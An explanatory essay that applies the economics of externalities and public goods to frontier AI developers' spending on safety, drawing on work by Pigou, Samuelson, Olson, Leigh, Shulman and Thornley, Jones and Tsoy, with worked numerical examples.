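# Do Private AI Developers Underprovide Safety? Externalities, Long-Run Public Goods, and How Firms Differ from Governments

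## Externalities, public goods and AI developers: the basic ideas

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers largely decide for themselves how much to spend on keeping their models from causing harm. They pay for that work, but much of the benefit goes to people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders, and who would suffer some of the damage if the developers did too little. Economists have two old concepts for such situations, the externality and the public good. Using either, they usually conclude that a self-interested payer will buy less protection than everyone together would want.

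### Developers and their safety work

There are few frontier developers because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and says it has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

Safety work means anything a developer does at a cost to lower the chance or size of harm from AI. It includes research, such as the finding that filtering a model's training data can keep the model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. It also includes safeguards around a finished model. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra protections because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A third kind is security, which means guarding the model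 itself against theft or tampering. The safety framework of the technology company G42, for example, lists encryption and access controls that require more than one person. The last kind is delay, which may be the most expensive. A developer that holds a model back for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious competitor. In the version of its framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, Meta undertakes not to release a model that it rates as high-risk.

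### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who have no part in the decision and is not reflected in any price the decider pays or receives. The idea goes back to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the English economist Arthur Pigou. He described a person who, in providing a paid service to a customer, helps or harms third parties but cannot charge them for the benefit or be made to compensate them for the harm. An investor's return on an investment (Pigou's "private net product") then differs from the total return to everyone (the "social net product").

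Pigou gave many examples, including a lighthouse that guides ships whose owners pay no toll and a landowner who breeds game and lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields. He considered scientific research the most important of the unpaid services, since many discoveries can be neither patented nor kept secret, and most of the reward soon passes from the inventor to the public. He excluded the income that an old producer loses to a better process, because buyers gain the same amount through lower prices.

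A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can readily exclude others. Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory in 1954. He wrote of "collective consumption goods" and had only the first feature, the absence of rivalry, in mind. For example, my listening to a symphony takes nothing away from yours. Richard Musgrave added the second feature a few years later, and economists now usually require both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the second with a streetlight. A man who pays for one on his road cannot stop his neighbour from walking in its light. A film in a cinema lacks the second feature because the cinema can turn people away, and fish in the open sea lack the first because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to others.

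The word "public" refers to these two features, so a private company can supply a public good. A good can also lose these features over time. Broadcasters once had no easy way to stop people from tuning in to the radio, but digital technology now lets them do so. The definition does imply that people cannot choose their own quantity of a public good. Residents of a country may disagree about how much national defence they want, but they all live with the same amount.

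Every public good creates a positive externality for those who did not pay for it, but some positive externalities come from goods that are not public. When a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, the orchard's owner receives a positive externality, but other growers may get nothing.

A group of scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 wrote that the world has to recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global. Their statement appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view on economic grounds. They argue that markets may supply too little safety because the costs come directly out of company profits, while individual companies "cannot fully capture" the benefits. Some kinds of safety work fit the definition of a public good better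 than others. Other developers can copy a published research result, but they gain much less from a lock on somebody else's server room.

The captured share of a measure is the fraction of its total benefit that goes to whoever pays for it. If a lamp over a front door is worth 20 to the household that pays for it and 80 to everyone else who uses the street, the household's captured share is one fifth. For a loaf of bread that the buyer eats alone, the share is close to one.

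Those who pay for a good are discouraged when they capture only a small share of its benefits. Those who benefit are tempted to free ride, leaving others to pay for a good they will enjoy anyway. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) concluded from this, contrary to much of the social science of his day, that rational and self-interested members of a large group will not act voluntarily for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is. Someone has to compel them or offer each member a separate reward for contributing.

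Olson made an exception for small groups, in which some members may well act. Even then, they usually stop short of the level that would be best for the group, and the larger members tend to carry an unfair share of the burden. Both parts of his argument bear on AI, because frontier developers are a small group, while the people their safety work protects are a very large group with no obvious way to organize and pay for it.

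### Samuelson's rule, and an example with three developers

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. The answer depends on marginal benefit and marginal cost, that is, the benefit and the cost of one more unit. With bread, one more loaf feeds whoever buys it, and the buyer need only compare personal benefit with price. One more unit of a public good benefits many people at once, so all their benefits belong in the comparison. Society should keep adding units up to the point where

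MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, MBₙ the marginal benefit to the last, and MC the marginal cost. Economists often shorten the left-hand side to ΣMBᵢ. The textbook chapter *17.4 Public Goods* points out that marginal cost is not summed across people, because they consume a public good together but it is produced like any other good.

A private payer, say person 1, stops earlier, where

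MB₁ = MC

Everything that the other people would have gained from further units drops out of the decision.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a new method of filtering training data would cost 10 to develop, and any developer could then use it. It would be worth 6 to each of three developers and 30 to everyone else, so the total benefit would be 48, or 38 after subtracting the cost. For an all-or-nothing project like this, Samuelson's rule reduces to comparing total benefit with cost. The project is worth doing because 48 exceeds 10.

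One developer on its own compares 6 with 10 and declines. The three together would gain 18, which is more than enough to justify paying 10, but they still have to divide the bill. Suppose that whichever developers commit to the project must complete it and split the cost equally. Each developer then faces these payoffs:

| Other developers that commit | Its net gain if it commits | Its net gain if it stands aside |
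|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 10 = −4 | 0 |
| One | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| Two | 6 − 3.33 = 2.67 | 6 |

In every row, a developer does better by standing aside. All three developers can work this out, so none commits, and each ends up with nothing when it could have had 2.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-person version, known as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Punishing a free rider is also awkward, because if two developers are willing to pay and the third is not, the two can refuse to go ahead, but then they lose the method themselves. The encyclopedia's entry on *The Free Rider Problem* makes this point about groups in general.

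The developers could avoid this outcome by signing a contract under which nobody pays unless all three do. Each would sign, because the choice would then be between gaining 2.67 and gaining nothing. Alternatively, one developer might have enough at stake to act alone. If the method were worth 11 to the market leader, the leader would pay the full 10 and the other two would benefit without paying. Olson calls a group with such a member a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may play that member's role in AI safety.

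Even when the developers cooperate, they leave out the benefit of 30 that goes to everyone else. If the project costs 10, this omission does no damage, because their own combined benefit of 18 exceeds the cost. If it costs 25, three developers in perfect agreement would turn it down, although its total benefit to society is 48.

The gap among the firms therefore blocks measures that cost between 6 and 18, which the firms would buy together if they could make a binding agreement. The gap between the industry and everyone else blocks measures that cost between 18 and 48, and no agreement among developers alone can close it.

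With the same figures, a single developer captures one eighth of the benefit (6 out of 48) and the industry as a whole captures three eighths. These fractions matter most for safety work that comes in degrees, such as the number of weeks a company spends testing a model. A developer that captures one eighth of the benefit of each extra unit stops when that eighth equals the unit's cost, so the last dollar it spends still produces eight dollars of benefit for the world. The last dollar would produce about $2.67 if the three developers acted as one, and exactly $1 under Samuelson's rule.

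Real cases are harder, mainly because nobody can observe the 6s or the 30. Beneficiaries who expect to be charged according to how much they say they value a good have a reason to understate that value. We can tell the direction of the error from the arithmetic, but we would need some estimate of the captured share to know its size.

### Withholding a benefit and imposing a harm

The developers in the example fail to supply something useful. A company can also fail in a different way, by making other people worse off. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask how outsiders would have fared if the company had done nothing. A developer that declines to study the weaknesses of other firms' models leaves outsiders where they were. But when a developer's model lets people make sexual images of others without consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm. Bengio and colleagues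 use this case to show how a product can cost society more than it costs to develop.

A company does too little of an activity when it cannot charge for the benefits, and too much when it does not pay for the harms. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 20 to the developer and its customers together but harms outsiders by an amount worth 30. A developer that ignores the outsiders will release the model, leaving society 10 worse off.

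The two descriptions can apply to the same act. Pigou included smoke prevention in his list of unpaid services, along with the lighthouse, even though the smoke comes from the factory's own chimney. In the same sentence he called the smoke a heavy uncharged loss to the community. The choice of description hardly matters to the factory owner's calculations, because an owner who suffers only a small share of the smoke damage gains only a small share of the benefit from preventing it. It matters much more to what the neighbours can reasonably demand, since people who want a lighthouse generally expect to contribute to it, while people breathing someone else's smoke may expect the owner to pay.

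AI developers may both provide public goods and reduce negative externalities. Published research that makes everybody's models safer is something like a lighthouse, a public good, and the worry is that developers will produce too little of it. When developers add safeguards to their own models, they are closer to a factory owner who cleans up the chimney, because they reduce the harm their own product does to others.

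Economists and philosophers argue that governments spend too little on protection from global catastrophe because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people, while present taxpayers at home pay for it. A frontier AI developer also captures only part of the value of its safety work. But it answers to shareholders rather than voters, it may cause the danger as well as protect against it, and competition gives it separate reasons to hurry. Does the same explanation apply to these firms?

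## Why governments are said to underprovide long-run public goods

The argument that governments spend too little on protection from global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Protection from global catastrophe benefits people in all countries.
2. Most of the people who benefit may not have been born yet.
3. Governments answer to their present citizens.
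4. Each government therefore spends less on protection than would be best for everyone.

To explain what governments actually spend, the argument must also assume that they buy at least the protection that is worth its cost to their own citizens, and that assumption is doubtful.

### From Posner to Leigh

The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Using economists' estimates of the monetary value of saving a life, he argued that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such events.

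An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or permanent collapse. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called protection from such a catastrophe a global public good whose benefits extend to all later generations, so even a world government would capture little of the value if it answered only to the living. Toby Ord also discussed the difficulty of benefits being spread across both countries and generations in *The Precipice* (2020), and estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six.

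Tyler John and William MacAskill focused on the third premise. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, they blamed short-sighted policy partly on the design of political institutions, and proposed citizens' assemblies and a legislative chamber to represent future generations.

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, drew on much of this work in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania. The text, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), gives five reasons why societies spend too little on their own survival:

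- **Future people:** they cannot vote, sue or pay for their own protection.
- **Other countries:** a lower risk of extinction is a global public good, so each country can free ride on the rest.
- **Innovation:** companies and states profit from building powerful technologies, while rivals and later generations share the gains from making them safe.
- **Uncertainty:** nobody has a long run of past cases from which to estimate the risk.
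- **Politics:** successful prevention is invisible, so politicians get more credit for responding to a crisis than for averting one.

Leigh also offers a simple model. The probability of extinction, P, depends on the stock of dangerous capability, A, and the stock of defensive capacity, D. Easier pathogen design and more autonomous AI models add to A. Disease surveillance and AI alignment research add to D. P rises with A and falls with D, and mitigation effort, M, can work through either:

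dP/dM = (∂P/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂P/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product measures the reduction in risk from restraining dangerous capability, and the second measures the reduction from strengthening defences. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders restrains A, while stockpiling vaccines raises D. Leigh claims that society gains more from an extra unit of M than whoever pays for it does.

Leigh attributes this gap to all five forces together. But two of them, uncertainty and the politics of prevention, are not externalities and could lead a country to spend too little even if it were the only country on Earth.

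### How much of the benefit a state captures

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If it pays for a measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe equally for everyone, its citizens receive about 4 per cent of the benefit to people now alive, and this is its captured share. A government that counts only its citizens' benefit would stop spending when another dollar brought them just $1 of benefit, even though that dollar would bring about $25 of benefit to everyone now alive.

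Now suppose the measure is worth nine times as much to future people as to present ones. The total benefit rises to 1,000, but the state's living citizens still receive 4. Their share falls to 0.4 per cent, and the last dollar the state spends produces $250 of total benefit.

International cooperation can close only part of this gap. If all governments acted as one, they would capture 10 per cent of the benefits, because they cannot collect contributions from people who are not yet born.

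The assumption that everyone benefits equally fits extinction better than lesser disasters. The economist Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced their own risk more than other people's, and that a government that invests in vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A state captures more than 4 per cent of the benefit of such measures.

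Governments sometimes do take outsiders into account. The Biden administration, for example, counted harm to people abroad when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. If citizens care about foreigners and descendants, a government that responds to its voters will internalise some of the benefit to both.

### Do people who may never exist count?

The factor of nine in the example depends on a dispute in ethics. Leigh takes the two main positions from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, a larger sum of wellbeing is better, so a world with more happy people is better, and extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but those who would have been born later lose nothing, because they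 never exist.

For a measure that prevents extinction, whether the 900 belongs in the sum depends on which of these views one takes. Without it, the state's captured share goes back up to 4 per cent. Catastrophes with survivors are different, because later generations will be born into the damaged world.

Economists commonly discount future benefits by 3 to 5 per cent for each year of delay. If the 900 arrives fifty years from now, a rate of 5 per cent cuts it to about 78 and raises the captured share to 2.2 per cent. Leigh objects to discounting lives this way, noting that at 5 per cent, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now.

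Another difficulty with the total view is that, without much discounting, it would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk, as Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* A government might have to cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers large salaries to work on something less dangerous. Voters would not accept this, so by the total view's standard practically every democratic government spends too little and always will.

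Shulman and Thornley propose that governments instead ask what living citizens are willing to pay to benefit future people. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they consider enough to build extensive refuges where survivors could begin again. People could become willing to pay more if they thought about the long-term consequences of extinction. In one survey they cite, prompting people to do so raised the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors, from 23 to 50 per cent.

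### Generations that take risks in turn

Self-interested generations do not necessarily take too many risks, even by a standard that counts the welfare of every future person. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models successive generations, each deciding whether to use a new technology. Each generation lives for two periods and makes its choice when young. Using the technology gives the young a guaranteed benefit, s. If the technology is unsafe, each use also has a probability λ of causing a catastrophe, which lowers the payoffs of the young and the old by 1 each. Nobody knows whether the technology is unsafe, but everyone agrees on the probability, p, that it is.

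A young generation that looks no further than the present goes ahead if its gain, s, is greater than its expected harm, pλ. Counting the old as well doubles the expected harm, so s would have to be greater than 2pλ. If s is 0.2, λ is 0.5 and p is 30 per cent, the young gain 0.2 and expect to lose 0.15, so they go ahead. The old gain nothing and expect to lose 0.15, so the two generations together are 0.10 worse off in expectation. A generation may even hurry to get the benefit first if it expects its successors to endanger everyone anyway.

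A generation may also take too little risk. Each use that passes without disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. In the example, one such use lowers p from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. Later generations benefit from this knowledge but cannot pay for it. The generation that took the risk may even suffer from reassuring its successors, since it will be old when they use the technology more boldly. Pitsuwan therefore finds some equilibria with too much risk-taking and others with too little.

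An irreversible catastrophe gives society more reason for caution. Suppose s and λ are the same as before, and each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before it. By Pitsuwan's formulas, a planner who cared about every generation would use the technology only if p were below about 10 per cent. Self-interested generations would use it up to a threshold between 17 and 28 per cent, depending on what they expected of one another. They take too much risk in this case, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the total view, because in the model all the later generations are born whatever happens.

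### The objection from present citizens' own interest

Shulman and Thornley calculate that the United States government buys far less protection than would be worth the cost to its own voters. If they are right, externalities can't be the whole explanation, because they only account for a government neglecting benefits to people who don't elect it.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Together these estimates imply a risk of about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

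To reduce the risk, Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control measures and AI safety research. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion over the decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money is for pandemics, with at most $10 billion each for nuclear weapons and AI. They assume the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

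Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, the average American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. US agencies value such savings by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, estimated for instance from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion.

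The calculation counts only benefits to Americans. Valued at the same rate, the 5 million lives saved worldwide would be worth about $18 trillion. Americans would receive less than 4 per cent of that benefit, but this is still more than the $400 billion they would pay.

The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a cautious estimate but do not derive from the individual measures. With their other figures unchanged, the package would cost living Americans more than it benefits them if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. But their figures are deliberately unfavourable to the package. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

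Externalities still matter for more expensive measures. On the cautious figures, the same reduction in risk would not be worth $1 trillion to the United States alone, but a coalition of countries would gain by sharing the cost.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a related case about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from an official value of about $10 million per American life, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, this could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP annually, depending on how effective the spending was. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent.

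Jones then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best division,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the fraction of income that goes on reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's low guesses are 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for V, which imply spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP. His fuller calculations give higher figures:

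| | Shulman and Thornley | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The US government | One economy acting as a single person |
| Risk over ten years | 1.85% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion | 1% chance of extinction, half of it removable |
| Value of an American life | $7 million | $10 million |
| Effect of spending | $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 point | One year's GDP removes half of the removable risk |
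| Weight on future generations | None needed | None |
| Main result | $646 billion of benefit, $517 billion of it to Americans now alive | Best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Giving weight to as many future people as are alive today raised the average to 18.4 per cent.

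These results need caution because the model compares ten years of payments with a value of life measured in single years. In the main case of the March 2025 version, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones values the remaining life of an average American ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP, less than a third of its cost. When the payments and the value of life are in the same units, the main case no longer justifies any spending.

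The central question, then, is how much it costs to reduce the risk. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion. At the rate in Jones's main case, the reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from $400 billion would cost the United States about $12 trillion. Jones's model also cannot show whether one country would gain by acting alone. As Chevalier notes, Jones does not specify who would spend the money, and a single representative person has nobody to free ride on. The objection therefore rests mainly on Shulman and Thornley's work, and on whether cheap measures like theirs exist.

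### Causes other than externality

Asteroid defence is a useful test case because engineers understand asteroids better than they understand AI risk. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the risk of losing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. The calculation is rough, as she says, and it assumes that further spending would have been just as effective. But it counts only American lives, so benefits to foreigners cannot by themselves explain why the United States did not spend more.

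Lack of public support does not seem to explain the low spending either. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 per cent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it at all. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge how much to spend on a very unlikely threat, which would leave officials under little pressure to spend more. She also allows that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Free riding remains likely in other countries, most of which spend almost nothing on asteroid defence.

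Elections also discourage spending on prevention, because a politician who pays for it this year may be out of office before anyone can tell whether it worked. The losers include the politician's own voters, so this is a failure of representation rather than a cost that one country imposes on others. Uncertainty can also lead a government to underestimate a risk and spend too little on it, even if it cares about everyone.

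Inattention is harder to classify. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have a personal incentive to campaign for one, because each campaigner bears much of the burden and receives little of the benefit. Voters have little incentive to learn about the risks for the same reason. This is also free riding, but it occurs among citizens of one country, so their own government could in principle correct it without waiting for other states to act or giving weight to future generations.

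Present citizens may also be unwilling to give up a technology's economic benefits. The economist Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that nobody is slowing the development of AI because "its economic value is too high". The package whose cost Shulman and Thornley estimate consists mostly of equipment, research and monitoring, and wouldn't require anyone to give up a valuable technology. A government that refuses to slow such a technology may be neglecting foreigners and future people while doing what its own voters want.

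## Which safety work is a public good and which the market pays for

The argument that governments underprovide protection depends on how much of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people. For an AI developer, the share of the benefit it captures depends on the kind of safety work. Some work mainly benefits customers, who can pay for it, while other work mainly benefits strangers, who can't. The claim that the market neglects "safety" as a whole is therefore too broad to test.

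### Five kinds of safety work

Blomquist and colleagues use a grid to classify goods that lack one or both features of a public good. An oil reserve lacks both and is a private good. Ocean fish are a common good because they run out, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve extra users at no loss to the rest, but its owner can exclude anyone who doesn't pay.

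Suppose a developer trains its model to make fewer mistakes when writing code. The improvement serves every customer at once and excludes people who don't pay, so strictly it is a club good. But it affects the developer's decision as a private good would. The customers who pay for the model are the ones who would otherwise have lost time to the mistakes, so the developer can recover much of the improvement's value through its prices.

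Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Any number of developers can use a new method. It is excludable while its discoverer keeps it secret, but becomes a public good once published. Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI researchers have traditionally published openly, and that even temporarily restricted methods tend to influence practice elsewhere eventually.

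A safeguard that the developer keeps secret is harder to classify. For example, a developer may hide the design of a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, either to stay ahead of competitors or to keep attackers from learning how to get around it. The design is then like a club good with one member, since others could use it at no loss to the owner but have no access. The filter's effect, however, is to reduce the danger that the developer's own model poses to people who never dealt with the company and whom it can't charge. Most customers gain nothing extra from the filter, and they lose a little whenever it blocks a harmless request.

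Information about a model's dangers is also useful to many people at once. If a developer finds that a certain style of question gets past its safeguards, other developers can check their own models for the same weakness, and governments and customers can take precautions. But the company that publishes the finding gets the bad publicity, so it may lose more than it gains. Publication can also teach attackers how to get past the safeguards. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure for safety advances that are too sensitive to publish in full. If developers shared reports of dangers in this way, the reports would be a club good.

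A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Securing them is partly a private good, because a guard who watches one company's servers isn't watching another's. The company has a strong reason to pay for this security, since a thief could pass its expensive model to a competitor. Outsiders want to keep the model away from criminals and hostile governments, whatever its commercial value. A model loses much of its market value when a better one appears but may remain just as useful for an attack, so a company that considers only its own losses may relax its security too early.

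### Where the public-good label fits badly

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable, which is a public good, from the means of producing it. Those means include private goods such as computing power, money and specialist staff. Research results and safety standards lose nothing when more people use them, but a company or a state can withhold them. A state may do so to keep a technological lead, even if sharing them would make everyone safer.

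Calling AI safety a public good could also weaken accountability. People often hold leading developers and powerful states responsible for it. If safety is treated as a global good that everyone should help provide, those with the most control over the danger may find it easier to avoid the cost. This concern is strongest for safeguards and security, where the danger comes from the company's own model, and weaker for published research. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies will invest less if the public expects them to pay for research and then give away their advances.

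Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether some measures have excludable benefits even though their failure harms everyone. The secret filter seems to be one. The company can use patents or secrecy to keep the design to itself, but if the filter fails and someone releases a pathogen, the harm will extend beyond the company.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

Public goods also differ in how separate contributions combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished goods that depend on total effort, the usual case, from those that depend on the best single effort or the weakest. Protecting the ozone layer depended on total effort, because each country's cut in the gases that damaged it added to the rest. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one successful effort, so a second adds nothing. To illustrate the weakest-effort case, Hirshleifer imagined a low island where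 each resident maintains a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the sea gets in.

Suppose three developers put efforts of 2, 5 and 8 into some kind of safety work:

| What decides the result | Protection for everyone | Protection if the middle developer adds 1 | Safety work of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | 16 | Finding and reporting dangers |
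| Best effort: max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 8 | A published interpretability method |
| Weakest effort: min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 2 | Securing weights, safeguards against misuse |

The fit is approximate. Testers add to each other's work when they find different flaws, but a second report of the same flaw adds little. Interpretability methods usually build on earlier ones, so total effort also matters for them. Blomquist and colleagues give an example that fits best effort more closely, a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended).

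Security depends on the weakest effort because a thief who wants a model with some dangerous ability needs only one copy and can target the least protected developer. A person whose request one model refuses can likewise try another. This holds only among models with the same ability. If the market leader's model can do something dangerous that no other model can, the outcome depends on that developer's own security and filters. The table omits reliability because each customer depends on one supplier.

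When safety depends on total effort, each developer has a reason to leave the work to the others. When it depends only on the best effort, one developer has to pay for all of it and will do so only if its own benefit is large enough. Free riding is less attractive when safety depends on the weakest effort, because a developer that falls below the rest also lowers its own protection. Each has a reason to match the others but not to exceed them, so the developer with the least to lose sets the level for everyone. In the table's last row, the developer at 8 would achieve more by giving its methods to the one at 2 than by spending more on its own safety. A developer that keeps its safeguards secret can therefore harm itself as well as others.

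### What customers pay for

Customers already give developers a reason to prevent some accidents. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, hallucination, in which language models present invented claims as fact, probably slows the adoption of AI in high-stakes work such as core financial operations. A developer that solved it would therefore gain a substantial advantage. Trout expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing accidents like this, which happen fairly often and hurt paying customers.

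Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Public benchmarks compare how often models hallucinate, and reviewers document errors in the code that models write. Customers know less about how companies use their data. Business customers find safety even harder to judge, because models are complex and change quickly, and a system used across a whole firm can have effects the buyer didn't foresee.

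Customers have the most trouble seeing the benefit of work that reduces the risk of rare catastrophes. If a developer lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, society is much safer, but customers will almost certainly observe no disaster in either case. Trout concludes that work on such risks brings no reliable competitive advantage. A company under pressure to raise revenue quickly has even less reason to do it.

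As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. When the examples of such research included biased decisions by AI, a frequent but less severe problem, a similar share wanted a higher priority but fewer answered "much more". This is consistent with neglect of catastrophic risks in particular, though opinions about priorities don't measure what companies spend. Trout argues for a form of compulsory insurance and works for a company that sells insurance against AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.

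AI developers share the reputation of their industry. Buyers who can't judge an individual product tend to judge the industry instead, so careless companies benefit from the care of others. This makes reputation a public good among the firms, and a single bad accident can ruin it. It took a serious accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for American operators to realise they were "hostages of each other" and set up a body to police their own standards. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but emphasises that federal regulators were there as a check.

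### One provider and several competing clients

How much safety will customers' demand buy? Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs. But if it gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The companies act in this order:

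1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model that all the clients will use.
2. The provider and each client bargain over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add to its own version.
4. The clients choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It gains from safety only because clients will pay a higher fee for a safer model. (Tsoy finds that moving part of the clients' liability to the provider would raise the fee and change nothing else.)

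A client's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident costs that training can reduce, and N is the effective amount of safety data. If β is 1, doubling the data halves those accident costs. The client contributes k and the provider contributes n, which includes a baseline of 1 for the safety the model already has. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit a client's task less well than the client's own data do.

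A client adds data until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. It gains from having fewer accidents, and also from winning customers from its rivals, since lower costs let it sell more. Economists call this second gain business stealing, because the rivals lose what the client wins. Suppose some extra data would save one client 100 at its present output, and the clients' products are moderately similar. From Tsoy's formulas, the effects are:

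| | Three clients | Eight clients |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the client that invests | 111 | 121 |
| Loss to all its rivals | 44 | 85 |
| Net gain in industry profit | 67 | 36 |
| Gain in industry profit and to consumers | 133 | 118 |

With three clients, the client that invests would pay up to 111 for these data, although the industry as a whole gains only 67. Competing clients therefore buy more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Tsoy shows this holds for any number of clients.

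Whether they also buy more than is best for the market, with consumers included, depends on the number of clients, m, and on the similarity of their products, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. They do so only if

γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

At γ = 0.5, the value in the table, this requires at least eight clients. Three clients buy too little, since 111 is less than 133, and with only two the condition never holds.

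"Too much" has a narrow meaning here because the last row of the table counts only profits and the value consumers get for their money, not the harm that accidents do to consumers or anyone else. When Tsoy includes the harm to consumers, the best level of safety usually rises if training can prevent most of that harm. It can fall if much of the harm is unavoidable, because safer models make production cheaper, and the extra production leads to more accidents.

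The provider's work, by contrast, benefits all the clients at once. Suppose there are eight clients, each wants N to reach 10, a unit of data costs 1 for provider and clients alike, and ρ is 0.5. If n is 4, the provider supplies the equivalent of 2 units to each client, and each client adds 8. Raising n to 16 would cost the provider 12 more, but it would supply the equivalent of 4 units to each client and save each of them 2, or 16 in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of that saving, it would receive only 8 for spending 12, so it stops at 4.

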